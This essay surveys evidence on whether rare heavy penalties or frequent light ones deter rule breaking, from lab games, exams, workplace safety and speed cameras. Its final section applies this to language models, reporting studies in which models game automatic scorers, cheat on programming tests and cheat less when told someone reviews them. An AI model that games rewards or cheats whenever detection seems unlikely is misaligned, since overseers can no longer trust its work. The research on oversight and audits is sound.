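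The lottery saves money only if detecting violations is cheap and punishing them is expensive. Speed cameras are a plausible case, since a flash costs almost nothing compared with a court hearing. When an inspector has to visit a building to find a violation, most of the money has been spent before the notice goes out. Someone who has received nine notices without paying anything may also come to treat the tenth as they treat unpunished violations.

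### Odds on the screen and feedback after every choice

Roth and colleagues' pandemic game offers a test of whether stating the odds is enough to make people choose carefully when they face a rare heavy loss. The screen showed all the payoffs and probabilities throughout, and after each of the 60 rounds participants saw what they had earned and what the other choice would have paid.

In the basic version, a reckless choice carried a 2% chance of losing 60 points. A responsible choice earned nothing and carried the same risk if anyone else in the group of four was reckless. Another version added a perfect alert app that protected responsible players from others' recklessness. Two more versions replaced the alert with enforcement. One charged 1.2 points for every reckless choice. The other used the app that let 1 reckless choice in 20 escape with an extra 24 points.

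| Version | Average payoff, reckless | Average payoff, responsible, if nobody else is reckless | Average payoff, responsible, if someone else is reckless | Responsible choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | −0.22 | 0 | −1.20 | 9% |
| Alert | −0.22 | 0 | 0 | 9% |
| Certain charge | −1.42 | 0 | −1.20 | 85% |
| Charge with 1 in 20 escaping | −0.16 | 0 | −1.20 | 60% |

The 9% without enforcement is weak evidence of neglect, because once one player is reckless the others do better by being reckless too. The 9% with the alert is much stronger evidence, because in that condition a responsible choice always paid more on average, whatever the others did, and participants could read this on the screen. A small certain charge then had the effect that protection from other people had not.

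In the version with occasional escapes, the same tendency worked against recklessness. If each player chose responsibly 60% of the time, independently of the others, all three of a player's partners would be responsible only about one time in five. On average, a responsible choice would lose about 0.9 points and a reckless one 0.16. Most choices were still responsible, and people seem to have given too little weight to the rare gain of 24 points, as they had to the rare loss of 60 in the alert version. Enforcement can evidently work without lowering the average payoff from breaking a rule, as long as breaking it usually turns out worse than following it.

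In the first round, before anyone had any feedback, only 15% of choices with the alert and 28% without it were responsible. This counts against the idea that description alone makes people careful. If people had overweighted the 2% chance of losing 60 points because they had just read about it, many more should have started out safe. The study suggests that overweighting of described rare events depends on how the task is framed. A published 1-in-50 chance of a heavy fine may therefore fail to deter offenders from the first day, before they have any experience that could mislead them.

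The payment scheme weakened the incentives in this experiment. Besides fixed sums, participants could win a $1 bonus if their points exceeded a random threshold between −20 and 20. Someone who was reckless in all 60 rounds of the alert version had about a 30% chance of avoiding the loss and a 36% chance of incurring it exactly once, and would win the bonus about 47% of the time. Someone who was always responsible would win it about 50% of the time. Because the difference in expected pay was so small, the 9% could partly reflect participants who chose the more interesting button. However, participants didn't know the threshold rule, and they responded readily to points in the version with a certain charge.

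The researchers also dropped groups in which more than 20% of choices came too late. This left just over half of the 272 people who had started in the first three versions. They report that other cut-offs gave similar averages.

### A penalty that pushes people towards something worse

Every version of the pandemic game offered two choices, so a person who stopped being reckless had to become responsible. Outside the laboratory, people usually have a third option. A driver who can no longer hold a phone, for example, may read messages on the dashboard screen. In *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when one risky choice is penalized and a more dangerous one is not.

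In their first experiment, 85 people made 100 choices in each of three games and saw the payoffs of every option after each choice. The safe option paid 3 points 45% of the time, an average of 1.35. The moderate risk paid 2 points, less a charge, and 3% of the time it caused an accident costing 20 points. The high risk paid 1.5 points and caused an accident 6% of the time, including every time the moderate risk did. The charge, which the researchers call a tax, was 0, 0.4 or 0.8 points, and people paid it whenever they took the moderate risk without an accident.

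| Result | No charge | Charge of 0.4 | Charge of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe choices | 43% | 58% | 63% |
| Moderate-risk choices | 50% | 36% | 14% |
| High-risk choices | 7% | 6% | 23% |
| Expected accidents per 100 choices | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

A fine of 0.4 lowered the accident rate. Doubling the fine to 0.8 made people choose the safe option slightly more often, but those who still took risks switched to the more dangerous option, and the accident rate rose most of the way back to its level without a fine.

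The explanation is how often each option looks better. With a charge of 0.4, the moderate risk gives 1.6 points when nothing goes wrong, still more than the 1.5 from the high risk. With a charge of 0.8, it gives 1.2, and the high risk looks better in 94% of rounds. On average the high risk still gives far fewer points (0.21 against 0.56) because it leads to more accidents, but a small sample of past rounds rarely contains one. Someone who used the full record would respond to the higher charge mostly by switching to the safe option.

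Models that rely on small samples predicted the U-shaped effect, unlike a model that averages all past outcomes, but they overstated it. The simpler sampling model predicted 2.8 accidents per 100 choices under the high charge, more than with no charge. People had 1.8, about the same as with no charge. The averaging model came closer to the choice rates overall, partly because the harm from the high charge shrank as people gained experience. Yakobi's group preregistered its hypotheses and describes them as only partly supported.

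Everyone played without a charge first, and people took fewer risks as they gained experience, so practice may explain some of the fall from 1.9 to 1.4. The comparison between the two charges doesn't have this problem, because their order was random.

A second experiment made the safe option less attractive in some games. When the safe option paid 0.6 points, the moderate risk was the best choice on average with a charge of 0.4, and the safe option was best with a charge of 0.8. The higher charge should therefore have helped anyone who used all the available data, but it had a clear negative effect.

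This limits the case for small certain penalties. They work by changing which option usually turns out best, so they work badly if the option that then usually turns out best is a worse offence. Stigler's thief, who knows the law, makes a similar calculation when he decides that he may as well take $5,000 if the punishment for taking five dollars is already extreme. In Yakobi's experiment, by contrast, the penalties were tiny and the mistake came from rare accidents. An authority that can detect only the milder of two offences would do well to check what its violators switch to.

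### What the tasks leave out

The experiments differ in how closely the task resembles breaking a rule, and in what people know when they break it.

| Experiment | What counted as a violation | Chance of a penalty or loss | Choices per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teodorescu and colleagues | Reporting a false result for money | Learned from outcomes | Many |
| Hakimov and Kajackaite | Reporting a false result for money | Uncertain whether checks existed | Many |
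| Erev and colleagues | Pressing one of two unmarked buttons | Learned from outcomes | 200 |
| Roth and colleagues | Choosing key B over key A | On the screen, with feedback | 60 |
| Yakobi and colleagues | Choosing either of two risky buttons | Learned from outcomes | 100 per game |
| Henderson | Misreporting a coin flip for money | Stated | 1 |
| Friehe and colleagues | Taking money meant for a charity | Fine stated, detection hidden | 1 |

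In three of these experiments, participants pressed buttons without knowing that one button stood for breaking a rule. This keeps guilt and the wish to look good out of the results, which helps to isolate learning. It also removes the restraint of the rule itself, which may be the main reason most people obey most rules. Engel notes in *Crime as Conditional Rule Violation* that participants in experiments follow even arbitrary, costly rules to an impressive degree without any enforcement. The violation rates in the button experiments are therefore probably a poor guide to how many people would break a real rule, though they are a better guide to how people behave when the rule itself doesn't restrain them.

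The stakes were small. In Yakobi's experiment an accident cost 2 cents, and final payments averaged $3.35 with a standard deviation of only 6 cents. The students in the early-punishment experiment earned a bonus of between $2 and $7 for 200 rounds. Cheats caught by Henderson's audit lost the dollar they had gained by lying. It is hard to know which way this biases the results. People may think harder about a fine that would cost a month's pay, and a loss of that size may also come to mind more easily than a rare loss of 32 points. The experiments cannot show whether a 1% chance of such a fine would stop influencing people's choices as quickly.

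The fines in these experiments also carried no stigma. A conviction can lead someone to lose a job or the respect of their neighbours, and these losses are often greater when the punishment is more serious. Leaving them out probably makes rare but heavy punishment look less effective than it is against offences that people regard as shameful. The omission matters less for offences such as unpaid parking, where the penalty is mostly financial. Teodorescu's group recommends more frequent inspections only for recurring violations by people who are not criminals.

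The timing of penalties probably works in the other direction. In the button experiments, every penalty arrived within seconds, whatever its size, but in practice heavy penalties tend to arrive late. Erev and colleagues give the example of an exam, where a supervisor can issue a warning on the spot but a severe punishment needs a long process of review and appeal. People give little weight to delayed outcomes, so a heavy fine that arrives months after the offence should deter less than the same fine delivered within seconds.

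In most of the repeated experiments, people also couldn't see what others were doing, except through the effect on payoffs. Engel's own experiment let participants learn how many of their peers had broken a rule. The more peers had broken it, the more likely participants were to do so too, and the more severely. In a follow-up study using written scenarios, the effect was strongest for speeding and weaker for tax evasion. If rare detection leads some drivers to speed, others who see them may start speeding too, without having learned from their own experience how likely a fine is.

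## Field studies of exams, workplace safety and speeding

Students who glance at a neighbour's paper, workers who leave out their earplugs and drivers who go slightly too fast repeat these small violations many times and are punished only occasionally. Unlike the laboratory games, these settings have real rules, onlookers and penalties that can take weeks to arrive. But field researchers seldom see unpunished violations.

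### Early warnings in exams

After simulating early punishment, Erev and colleagues ran an experiment at a university that had tried to stop cheating by threatening severe punishment. To support the threat, proctors drew a map of who sat where, usually as soon as the exam began. This kept them busy just when students were finding out how closely they were being watched.

Seven undergraduate courses each held their final exam in two rooms. Proctors in one room, chosen at random, were told to draw the seating map 50 minutes after the start. Proctors in the other room drew it immediately. Erev and colleagues assumed that proctors who were not busy with the map would respond to the first attempts at cheating with a look, a warning or a written comment. Afterwards, students rated how much cheating there had been compared with other exams. The table gives the average ratings, with the number of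 students in brackets.

| Course | Map at the start | Map after 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (multiple choice) | 1.83 (12) | 1.28 (14) |
| 2 | 2.00 (13) | 1.55 (18) |
| 3 | 2.25 (24) | 1.50 (27) |
| 4 | 2.20 (24) | 1.57 (21) |
| 5 (open book) | 1.81 (17) | 1.63 (19) |
| 6 | 2.58 (31) | 1.84 (19) |
| 7 | 2.36 (19) | 2.07 (13) |

Students rated cheating lower in the room with the late map in all seven courses. If the timing made no difference, this result would occur in about one in 128 experiments.

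These ratings measure perceived cheating. Nobody counted the warnings or the actual cheating, and students may perceive less cheating just because the proctor is watching the room. However, students who saw a proctor warn someone would have had more reason to report cheating, which would have reduced the measured difference. The difference was smallest in the open-book exam, where students had less to gain from cheating, but that is only one course.

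Even if cheating did fall, underweighting may not be the reason. A proctor who watches the room catches more cheating, and even a student who judged the risk perfectly would respond to that. Students in both rooms also still faced the threat of severe punishment. The experiment supports an inexpensive change in proctoring more than it supports any account of how students weigh the risk.

### Protective equipment and supervisors

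Workers who skip ear protection lose hearing years later, and those who skip other safety gear rarely have an accident as a result. Plonsky, Roth and Erev (2021), in *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions*, cite research by Dov Zohar and Ido Erev showing that, without a supervisor to enforce the rules, workers often fail to use protective gear even when they overestimate the risk. Barron and Yechiam found the same mismatch between their students' estimates and choices.

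Plonsky and colleagues also describe car buyers in Israel in the late 1990s. Most paid extra for a radio with a detachable front panel, which makes the radio less attractive to thieves, but after two weeks most had stopped detaching it. Two weeks without a theft gave them little reason to revise their estimates of the risk. But they may have learned how tedious it was to detach the panel, which would also explain why they stopped, even if they did not neglect the risk.

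A supervisor can attach a small, immediate consequence to a choice whose natural consequences are rare or late. *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002) describes a programme in which researchers repeatedly interviewed workers about how often their supervisor had talked with them about safety. Each supervisor and the section managers received the results weekly. According to *Managerial support and feedback consequences on behavioral safety maintenance*, an earlier study by Zohar of this kind of programme found that workers used hearing protection more and had fewer minor injuries. Zohar and Gil Luria reported similar results from an oil refinery and two food factories.

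A later field experiment, which Zohar (2014) presented at a conference, compared 14 workgroups whose supervisors received feedback with 14 control groups. Graduate students gave the feedback in only two individual sessions, using bar graphs. Two safety experts audited the groups without knowing which supervisors had received feedback. Zohar concluded that supervisors' messages can improve the safety climate, meaning the priority that workers believe safety has. But he noted that a result on the safety behaviour questionnaire was contrary to expectations, and attributed it to the project's methods.

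These programmes changed how often supervisors talked about safety. Those conversations can include praise as well as reprimands, and workers can learn from them whether their boss cares more about safety or speed. Workers may therefore have complied because they had learned what the boss wanted, regardless of how likely they thought they were to be caught. Nobody measured how likely a supervisor was to speak to a worker who wasn't wearing earplugs, so the results are only loosely comparable with the laboratory finding that frequent light enforcement works better.

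Supervisors can comment only on what they see. *The effect of workers' visibility on effectiveness of intervention programs* (Luria, Zohar and Erev, 2008) studied this limit with ear protection. Erev and colleagues cite it as similar to their own finding that frequent mild punishment loses its advantage when detection is unlikely.

The effects may also last only as long as the comments continue. The review *Behavioral safety interventions* reports that supervisor-led programmes, which were popular from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, changed behaviour only until the rewards and reprimands stopped. People who rely on a few recent outcomes would respond this way, but so would sensible people who noticed that nobody was checking any more.

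### What one speeding ticket does

Speed cameras provide much better data because they record drivers who break the rule without being punished. Říčany, a town of 16,000 people outside Prague, installed cameras on five commuter roads in 2014. Each pair of cameras measures a car's average speed over several hundred metres. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, analysed 26 million rides by more than 1.3 million cars over four years.

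The police issued a ticket only if the measured speed was at least 14 km/h above the limit, and they never published this cutoff. The fine was about $40, or about $85 for speeds at least 23 km/h above the limit. It did not rise for repeat offenders, and a ticket did not affect the driver's licence or insurance premium. A driver who already knew how the system worked would therefore have had no reason to slow down after paying a fine.

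Dušek and Traxler compared cars whose top speed over four months was just above the cutoff with cars whose top speed was just below it. Speeds did not bunch below the cutoff, which suggests that drivers did not know where it was, so chance largely determined who got a ticket. In the following four months, a ticket reduced the share of rides above the speed limit from about 30% to 20%. The share of rides fast enough for another ticket fell by 70%, from 0.7% to 0.2%.

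Comparing cars' behaviour before and after their first ticket gave almost the same estimates. Among 4,291 cars that the cameras recorded regularly, the effect appeared immediately and had not faded two years later.

Cars just above the second cutoff, where the fine was higher, slowed down slightly more than cars just below it, but the difference was statistically significant only in light traffic, and only weakly. This comparison included about 16,000 cars, against 225,000 at the first cutoff, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The journal version, *Learning from Law Enforcement* (2022), describes the added effect as "small but imprecisely estimated". In Hertie School's *Study shows pronounced learning effect among drivers*, Traxler made the stronger claim that the size of the fine did not matter for the change in behaviour.

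Other studies that Dušek and Traxler cite did find that severity matters. Hansen found that harsher punishment for aggravated drunk driving reduced reoffending further, and Goncalves and Mello found that drivers whose fines the police reduced reoffended more. The severity of the penalty therefore probably has some effect on drivers who have been punished, even if being caught at all matters more.

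### How likely a ticket was

About 13.5% of all rides exceeded the speed limit, and 0.3% of all rides, or about 2.2% of speeding rides, were fast enough for a ticket. The town sent about 56,000 tickets, equal to 1.6% of speeding rides, partly because some offences fell in a test phase without fines. The average fine was about $44, so the expected fine for a speeding ride was between 70 cents and a dollar.

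These averages resemble the rare detection in the running example, but no driver faced a 2% chance of being caught. A driver 10 km/h above the limit ran no risk of a ticket, and one 15 km/h above it was almost certain to get one. Someone who regularly drove 10 km/h too fast was therefore right to expect no ticket.

After getting a ticket, drivers cut their rides between 7 and 14 km/h above the limit by about half, much like their rides above the cutoff, even though rides in that range would never have brought a fine. They had not learned where the cutoff was. Dušek and Traxler call this coarse updating, meaning that the ticket made speeding in general seem more expensive. The town benefited from keeping the cutoff secret, since drivers who knew it could have driven just below it.

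### When the ticket arrives late

If people give delayed penalties less weight, they should learn less from a ticket the later it arrives. An early draft of Dušek and Traxler's *Experience with Punishment and Specific Deterrence* (2015) seemed to confirm this. Tickets that arrived within a month of the offence reduced speeding two to three times as much as later ones.

The later study, *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (Dušek and Traxler, 2024), found no such difference. It first used a backlog that had delayed some tickets by up to three months. It then used an experiment in which the town's software put offences in random order, so that some drivers got their tickets within days and others typically waited two to four weeks. Speeding fell by 34% to 44%, and neither sending tickets quickly nor delaying them had a robust effect on the size of the fall. However, when the town took four weeks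 or more to send a ticket, the share of drivers who paid on time fell by 7% to 9%.

The draft probably mismeasured speeding before the ticket. It compared the 12 weeks after a ticket arrived with the four weeks before, apparently including the ride that had caused the ticket. That very fast ride fell inside the four-week window only if the ticket arrived within four weeks of the offence. In those cases it made the driver's earlier behaviour look worse and the improvement look larger. The apparent advantage of quick tickets vanished at exactly four weeks, as we would expect if this explanation is right, and the later papers leave the offending ride out.

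The 2024 result weakens the argument that heavy penalties deter less because they arrive late, at least for people who have already received one. It is less informative about people deciding whether to risk a penalty that would take months to arrive. The experiment also could not compare tickets with a proctor's immediate warning, because even the quickest tickets took a day.

### Caught and uncaught drivers

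The hypothesis that people who learn from experience neglect rare fines mainly concerns people who have experienced no fines, or too few to show up in the outcomes they recall. A strong response to one ticket does not necessarily contradict it, because the ticket gave these drivers the experience that most people lacked.

Fewer than 4% of the cars ever received a speeding ticket. Those that did made 84 recorded rides on average, about 16 of them above the limit, and got 1.2 tickets, a rate of about 7% per speeding ride. The others made 16 rides on average, about two of them above the limit, and got no tickets. Neither group's ticket rate was close to the overall rate of about 2%, and most drivers without a ticket had so little experience that their choices provide almost no evidence of how they weigh a rare fine.

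The lasting response is harder to reconcile with a simple recall rule. Suppose a driver has 15 unpunished speeding rides and one ticket, and slows down whenever a random sample of five rides includes the ticket. The sample includes it 28% of the time, close to the observed fall of about a third. After 30 more unpunished speeding rides, this drops to 10%, so most of the effect should disappear. Yet the regularly recorded cars made about 230 rides each over two and a half years, and their response did not shrink. The hot stove effect can explain part of this, but these drivers still sped fairly often without being ticketed.

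A ticket may instead have taught drivers that the cameras were there. The cameras do not flash or look like ordinary speed cameras, so the letter was probably the first sign to many drivers that anyone issued fines there. Once they knew that a camera caught fast drivers automatically, another trip without a ticket gave them little reason to doubt it. With random inspections, people can learn little from one inspection about the next. The finding that drivers remember a ticket for two years may therefore not apply to ticket inspections on trains.

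The 17.5% of ticketed cars that later got a second ticket fit the recall rule's prediction better. After the first ticket, their share of speeding rides fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points over ten weeks. But these cars are in the group because they kept speeding, so a weak response is to be expected.

The evidence is thin for drivers who have not yet been caught, who matter most for the hypothesis. Dušek and Traxler found that among ticketed cars, speeding increased before the first ticket, as if drivers had tried higher and higher speeds until they got one. Learning from unpunished rides would produce this pattern, but so would selection, because the sample excludes drivers who sped up and then slowed down again without a ticket. A fairer test would follow all cars from their first recorded ride, including those that never got a ticket, and the camera data allow this.

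The cameras may also have deterred people who never received a ticket. Measurements in 2013, before the cameras, suggested that 30% of cars in Říčany exceeded the limit, more than twice the share of rides that did so later. However, the two figures may not be comparable, and there was no similar town without cameras for comparison.

### A field test that could separate the explanations

Drivers who keep speeding past a camera may not know the detection rate, may know it but give it too little weight, or may correctly judge that the time saved is worth more than the expected fine. Comparing drivers before and after a fine cannot distinguish these explanations, because it leaves out drivers who were never fined. A better study would randomly assign drivers to different enforcement policies and compare everyone in each group, fined or not.

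A town that can record every violation, as Říčany can, could divide drivers into three groups that face the same expected fine of 80 cents per violation.

| Group | Penalty for each violation | What drivers are told |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 2% chance of a $40 fine | The size of the fine |
| Informed | 2% chance of a $40 fine | The size of the fine and the exact rate |
| Certain charge | 80 cents every time | The charge |

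People who keep violating under the certain charge think the violation is worth more than 80 cents, so for them the detection rate really is too low. If the informed group violates more than the group with the certain charge, its members either underweight the rare fine or like risk. Timing could again help separate these explanations, since only neglect that comes from experience should grow with the number of unpunished violations. Any violations in the uninformed group beyond the informed group's level would point to ignorance of the detection rate, including sampling error.

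The comparison would be imperfect because drivers might treat a charge on every violation as a fee for permission and so violate more, which would hide underweighting in the informed group. A fourth group with a 20% chance of a $4 fine would help, because the penalty would still be a fine but would occur ten times as often.

At a detection rate of 2%, about two thirds of drivers would still have no fine after 20 violations, so the study would observe many of the people missing from the ticket data. The main obstacle is probably legal. Říčany let researchers randomise the order in which it processed tickets, but every driver in that experiment was due the same fine. A court may be less willing to let a town deliberately fine some drivers differently from others for the same offence.

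## Language models that learn a penalty rate from experience

A language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its answers depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and on its context, the text it receives before it answers. Companies now use such models as agents that edit files, run programs and place orders with little supervision. People may check only a small share of that work, so the agents' overseers face the same problem as a parking authority, where a violation usually brings a benefit and rarely a penalty.

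A model could learn the detection probability in three ways. Developers can penalise violations during training, which changes the weights. The context can hold a record of earlier violations and the outcome of each. The model's training data or instructions can also state the rate.

| Source of the rate | What carries it | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties during training | Weights | A habit that rewards and punishments have shaped |
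| Record of outcomes | Context or stored memory | A person choosing from remembered fines and escapes |
| Statement of the rate | Weights or context | A driver reading a notice |

Only choosing from a record of outcomes closely resembles a human decision from experience, because the model can consult particular outcomes when it chooses. A penalty in training leaves no such record. It makes some answers less likely, and the model may not be able to report how often penalties occurred. This effect remains in the weights even if the overseers later stop checking, unless someone trains the model again.

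### A hundred choices with the record in view

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave 110 people and two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, the kind of repeated gamble that psychologists use to study learning from experience. Both models were cheap at the time and have since been superseded.

In the task closest to a rare fine, one option always gave 0 points. The other gained 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise. This is like a violation that earns 1 point, with a 10% chance of detection and a fine of 11 points. The expected fine is 1.1 points, so a violation loses 0.1 points on average. Nobody told the players the odds. They chose 100 times and saw the results of both options after each choice. In some runs, the model's history was an ongoing conversation, and in others, every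 prompt listed all past rounds. Another task reversed the signs, so the second option usually lost 1 point and occasionally won 10.

| Player | Took the gamble with the rare loss | Took the gamble with the rare prize | Rare-loss choices matching the option that did better last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full list | 74% | 16% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, conversation | 85% | 14% | 94% |
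| GPT-4o mini, full list | 90% | 33% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini, conversation | 82% | 49% | 91% |
| People | 71% | 28% | 67% |

The models took the losing gamble in 74% to 90% of rounds, at least as often as people did. They avoided it right after a loss and almost entirely returned to it one round later. People reacted less sharply to a loss, and their caution rose and fell over many rounds in the wavy pattern that Plonsky and his colleagues had described. Horowitz and Plonsky conclude that models and people arrive at similar averages by different processes, and that the models mostly respond to the latest outcome.

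These percentages exaggerate the mistake a little. The gamble is only slightly worse than the safe option, and about 45% of 100-round sequences have nine or fewer losses, which leaves the gambler ahead. A player who averaged the whole record would therefore still gamble fairly often. But the models' choices matched such a player's in only 43% to 56% of rounds, even when the prompt included the complete list.

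Suppose an agent follows only the latest outcome and, like these models, sees each round what a violation would have brought. It commits a violation whenever one would have gone unpunished in the previous round, so its violation rate is 1 − p, where p is the detection probability. In the running example, where a violation gains 1 point, the rate is 95% with a 5% chance of a 30-point fine and 50% with a 50% chance of a 3-point fine. If people recall five outcomes, their rates are 77% and 19%. Frequent light fines still deter this agent better than rare heavy ones, but not as well as they would deter people who recall five outcomes. Raising the rare fine does nothing, since any fine above the gain deters the agent for only one round.

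A real agent that obeys a rule usually doesn't learn whether a violation would have been caught. When GPT-4o mini received its history as a conversation, it nearly followed a strategy that requires only the payoffs from its own choices, staying after a gain and switching after anything else. Across the four tasks in the study, 88% of its choices fitted this strategy. The strategy also explains the 49% in the table, because neither option usually produced a gain in the rare-prize task, so the model switched back and forth. An agent using this strategy would obey for one round after a fine, earn nothing, and go back to violating. It would break the rule in about 95% of rounds at a detection probability of 5%, and in about 67% at a probability of 50%.

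Horowitz and Plonsky required the models to answer with a single letter, which kept them from adding up their past outcomes in writing before choosing. This restriction may be the most important part of the design. A model that writes out its reasoning can easily total 100 outcomes, so the finding may be only weak evidence of how such a model would choose.

### Choosing from a finished history

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models, some of them trained in mathematical reasoning. Each model chose between the same pairs of gambles in two forms, one stating the payoffs and probabilities and the other listing 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. The models' own choices did not produce these payoffs, so a model could not distort its record by avoiding an option after a bad result. This makes the test more like free sampling than repeated rule breaking.

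The models fell into two groups: reasoning models, which usually chose the option with the higher average payoff, and conversational models, which were more sensitive to wording and to the order of the options. Among the leading commercial models, the reasoning models GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made similar choices from stated odds and from histories. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices differed more between the two, and those of GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 differed far more.

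Reasoning training alone did not remove the difference. Most of the smaller open models with this training (7 to 32 billion parameters) also moved sharply away from payoff-maximising choices when given histories. The larger ones stayed closer to payoff-maximising choices when given histories, and many models chose better with histories of 100 outcomes than with histories of 20.

The conversational models did not clearly neglect unlikely outcomes, either. Ge and colleagues fitted a prospect-theory curve to the choices. A parameter of 1 means accurate weighting, and a lower value means that small probabilities get too much weight. When given histories, the three commercial reasoning models scored 0.99 to 1.00, while the four conversational models scored between 0.72 and 0.98, which suggests some overweighting. The conversational models' choices also became much more random. The curve fitted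 those choices poorly, and Ge and colleagues warn against reading the parameters as precise estimates, so the safest conclusion is that these models used histories badly and erred in no consistent direction.

The study used only three basic pairs of options, and its rarest event had a probability of 10%, so it did not test 1% or 2% events. The 10% event appeared in a choice between a 10% chance of losing 7 and a 20% chance of losing 4, and in the same choice with gains instead of losses. A history of 20 outcomes omits a 10% event about 12% of the time, so even a model that makes perfect use of its history will sometimes choose differently from one that is given the odds. A history of the same length omits a 1% event 82% of the time, and no model, however capable, can learn about the event from a history that omits it.

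Neither study involved a rule or used a model released in 2026. No published experiment appears to have let a recent model break a rule repeatedly, penalised it at a set rate and recorded what it did next. The most direct evidence on whether models underweight rare detection therefore comes from gambles in which outdated models gave one-letter answers.

### Rare penalties in training

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that answers with high rewards become more likely. Suppose a model breaks a rule with probability q, which depends on a single weight θ. A violation earns g points and brings a fine f with probability p, and compliance earns nothing. The model's average reward is then

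J = q × (g − p × f)

and the basic method changes θ in proportion to the slope of J,

dJ/dθ = (dq/dθ) × (g − p × f)

The average update depends on the detection probability and the fine only through their product. In the running example the last bracket is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and it is the same if the detection probability is 50% and the fine is 3. A rare penalty therefore counts fully in the average update, and Becker's exchange of a lower detection probability for a proportionally larger fine leaves that update unchanged.

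Training, though, estimates the update from a batch of sampled attempts instead of using the true average. Each unpunished violation in the batch pushes the model towards violating with a strength of 1, and each punished one pushes it away with a strength of 29. If the batch contains N violations, the chance that none is punished is (1 − p)^N.

| Violations in the batch | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
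|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 33% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 1% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |

A batch without penalties teaches the model to violate more. Such batches become more common as the model violates less, because the chance of a penalty depends on the number of violations, not the number of attempts. In a batch of 500 attempts, a model that violates half the time commits about 250 violations, and one that violates 1% of the time commits about five. If each violation has a 5% chance of being detected, about three quarters of the second model's batches would contain no penalty.

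The model only partly resembles a person who recalls five outcomes, because its weights add up the effects of many batches. If each update is small, the result of a long run approaches the average. In the running example, with 1,000 violations, the chance that the pushes towards violating outweigh those against it is below 1%. A training run can supply far more violations than most people commit in a lifetime, so sampling error is a smaller problem for the model than for a driver, provided the model keeps producing violations to learn from.

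Clipping changes the average itself. Developers often cap extreme rewards or updates to keep training stable. If the cap limits a loss to 5 points, the net loss of 29 counts as 5, and the average reward for a violation becomes

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.70

which is positive, so training now encourages a violation that loses points on average. Any cap below 19 points reverses the sign. The same cap leaves frequent light enforcement untouched, because a fine of 3 makes the net loss only 2. Capping the size of the whole update has a related effect: it shrinks the batches that contain a heavy penalty and leaves the quiet ones alone. Here a rare fine really does get less weight than it deserves, although the cause is a setting in the software and has nothing to do with memory.

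Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, compared rare, heavy penalties with frequent, light ones. They trained a small model against an automatic scorer whose scores it could learn to raise without giving better answers. In each condition, random audits replaced the scorer's reward with a more reliable scorer's and fined the model for any gap between the two above a tolerance. The audit probability times the fine rate was always 1. Two other models then judged how often the trained model's answers were better than its answers from before this training.

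| Audit probability | Fine rate | Answers preferred to the original model's | Share of reward gain without a matching gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | none | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |

Frequent mild audits produced better answers than rare severe ones, by about 4 percentage points for each tenfold rise in audit probability. The rare severe audits were barely better than no audits. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to noise. Rare large fines produced extreme updates, so a handful of fined answers dominated what the model learned. The worst training signal was −28.7 under 2% audits and −7.5 under 20% audits.

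The last column is nearer to a violation rate than the quality ratings are, and it shows a different pattern. The 2% and 5% audits both halved it. Rare audits with heavy fines seem to have suppressed the unwanted behaviour without teaching the model to answer better. Audits also feed the more reliable score into training, and 20% audits do so ten times as often as 2% audits. Wang and colleagues tested this effect using 5% audits without a fine, which raised the preference rate only to 68.0%, but they did not run this test at 20%. The main comparison used a model of 1.7 billion parameters, very small by current standards, with three runs per condition.

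Penalizing every attempt avoids the noise of rare audits. *hacktrace* (2026) tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model that learned to pass programming tests. A passing answer earned 1 point. A monitor estimated, from 0 to 1, whether the model had cheated on each attempt, and that estimate times a weight was deducted from the score. Without deductions, 82% to 91% of passing answers were cheats. With a weight of 2 or 10, the share fell to between 1% and 5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. Weak penalties did not work. These results fit the expected-payoff account, since a cheat the monitor is sure about loses 1 point at a weight of 2 but would still be a net gain at a weight below 1.

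### Telling a model that someone will check

Most tests of recent models describe a check to the model instead of letting it experience one, and the description usually doesn't include a numerical risk of being caught.

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) used programming tasks in which one automatic test contradicts the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, cheated on 22 of 60 tasks. It cheated on 8 when an added sentence said that an AI reviewer would read the full transcript, on 6 when the sentence said that a person would review the work, and on 6 when it read "This session is recorded." None of these sentences mentioned a penalty. A plain instruction not to cheat in this way reduced cheating the most, to 1 task in 60, so the notices may have worked more as reminders of the rule than as information about risk.

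Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 similar tasks, half the time with a note that a human auditor would review every file change. The note's effect was not statistically significant after correction for testing several hypotheses. Two Claude models, including Sonnet 5.5, never cheated, so the note could not improve their behaviour. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of attempts, a Qwen model in 69% and a DeepSeek model in 65%. In a later test, the models were given one sentence saying that the specification takes priority over the tests, and none cheated in 280 attempts.

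The two studies disagree about the effect of notices of review, but in both, clarifying what the rule requires reduced cheating more than mentioning a check did. Sonnet 5.5 cheated 22 times in 60 on one set of tasks and never on a similar set, which also suggests that details of the prompt can matter more than the chance of being caught.

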